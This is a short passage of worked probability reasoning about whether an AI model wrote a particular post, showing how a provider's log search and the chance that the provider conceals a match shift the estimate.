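The same calculation can include a log search. Suppose a search would find 95 percent of the model's genuine outputs, and the provider reports no match for the post. The chance of that result is 5 percent if the model wrote the post and nearly 100 percent if it didn't. The ratio of 112 therefore falls to about 5.6, and a starting estimate of 5 percent rises only to 23 percent.

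This assumes that the provider reports honestly. If there is a 10 percent chance that it would conceal a match, the probability of hearing "no match" when the model did write the post rises from 5 to 14.5 percent. The combined ratio is then about 16, and the final probability rises from 23 to 46 percent. Having an independent expert run the search would remove most of that doubt, which would help the provider if its denial was true.
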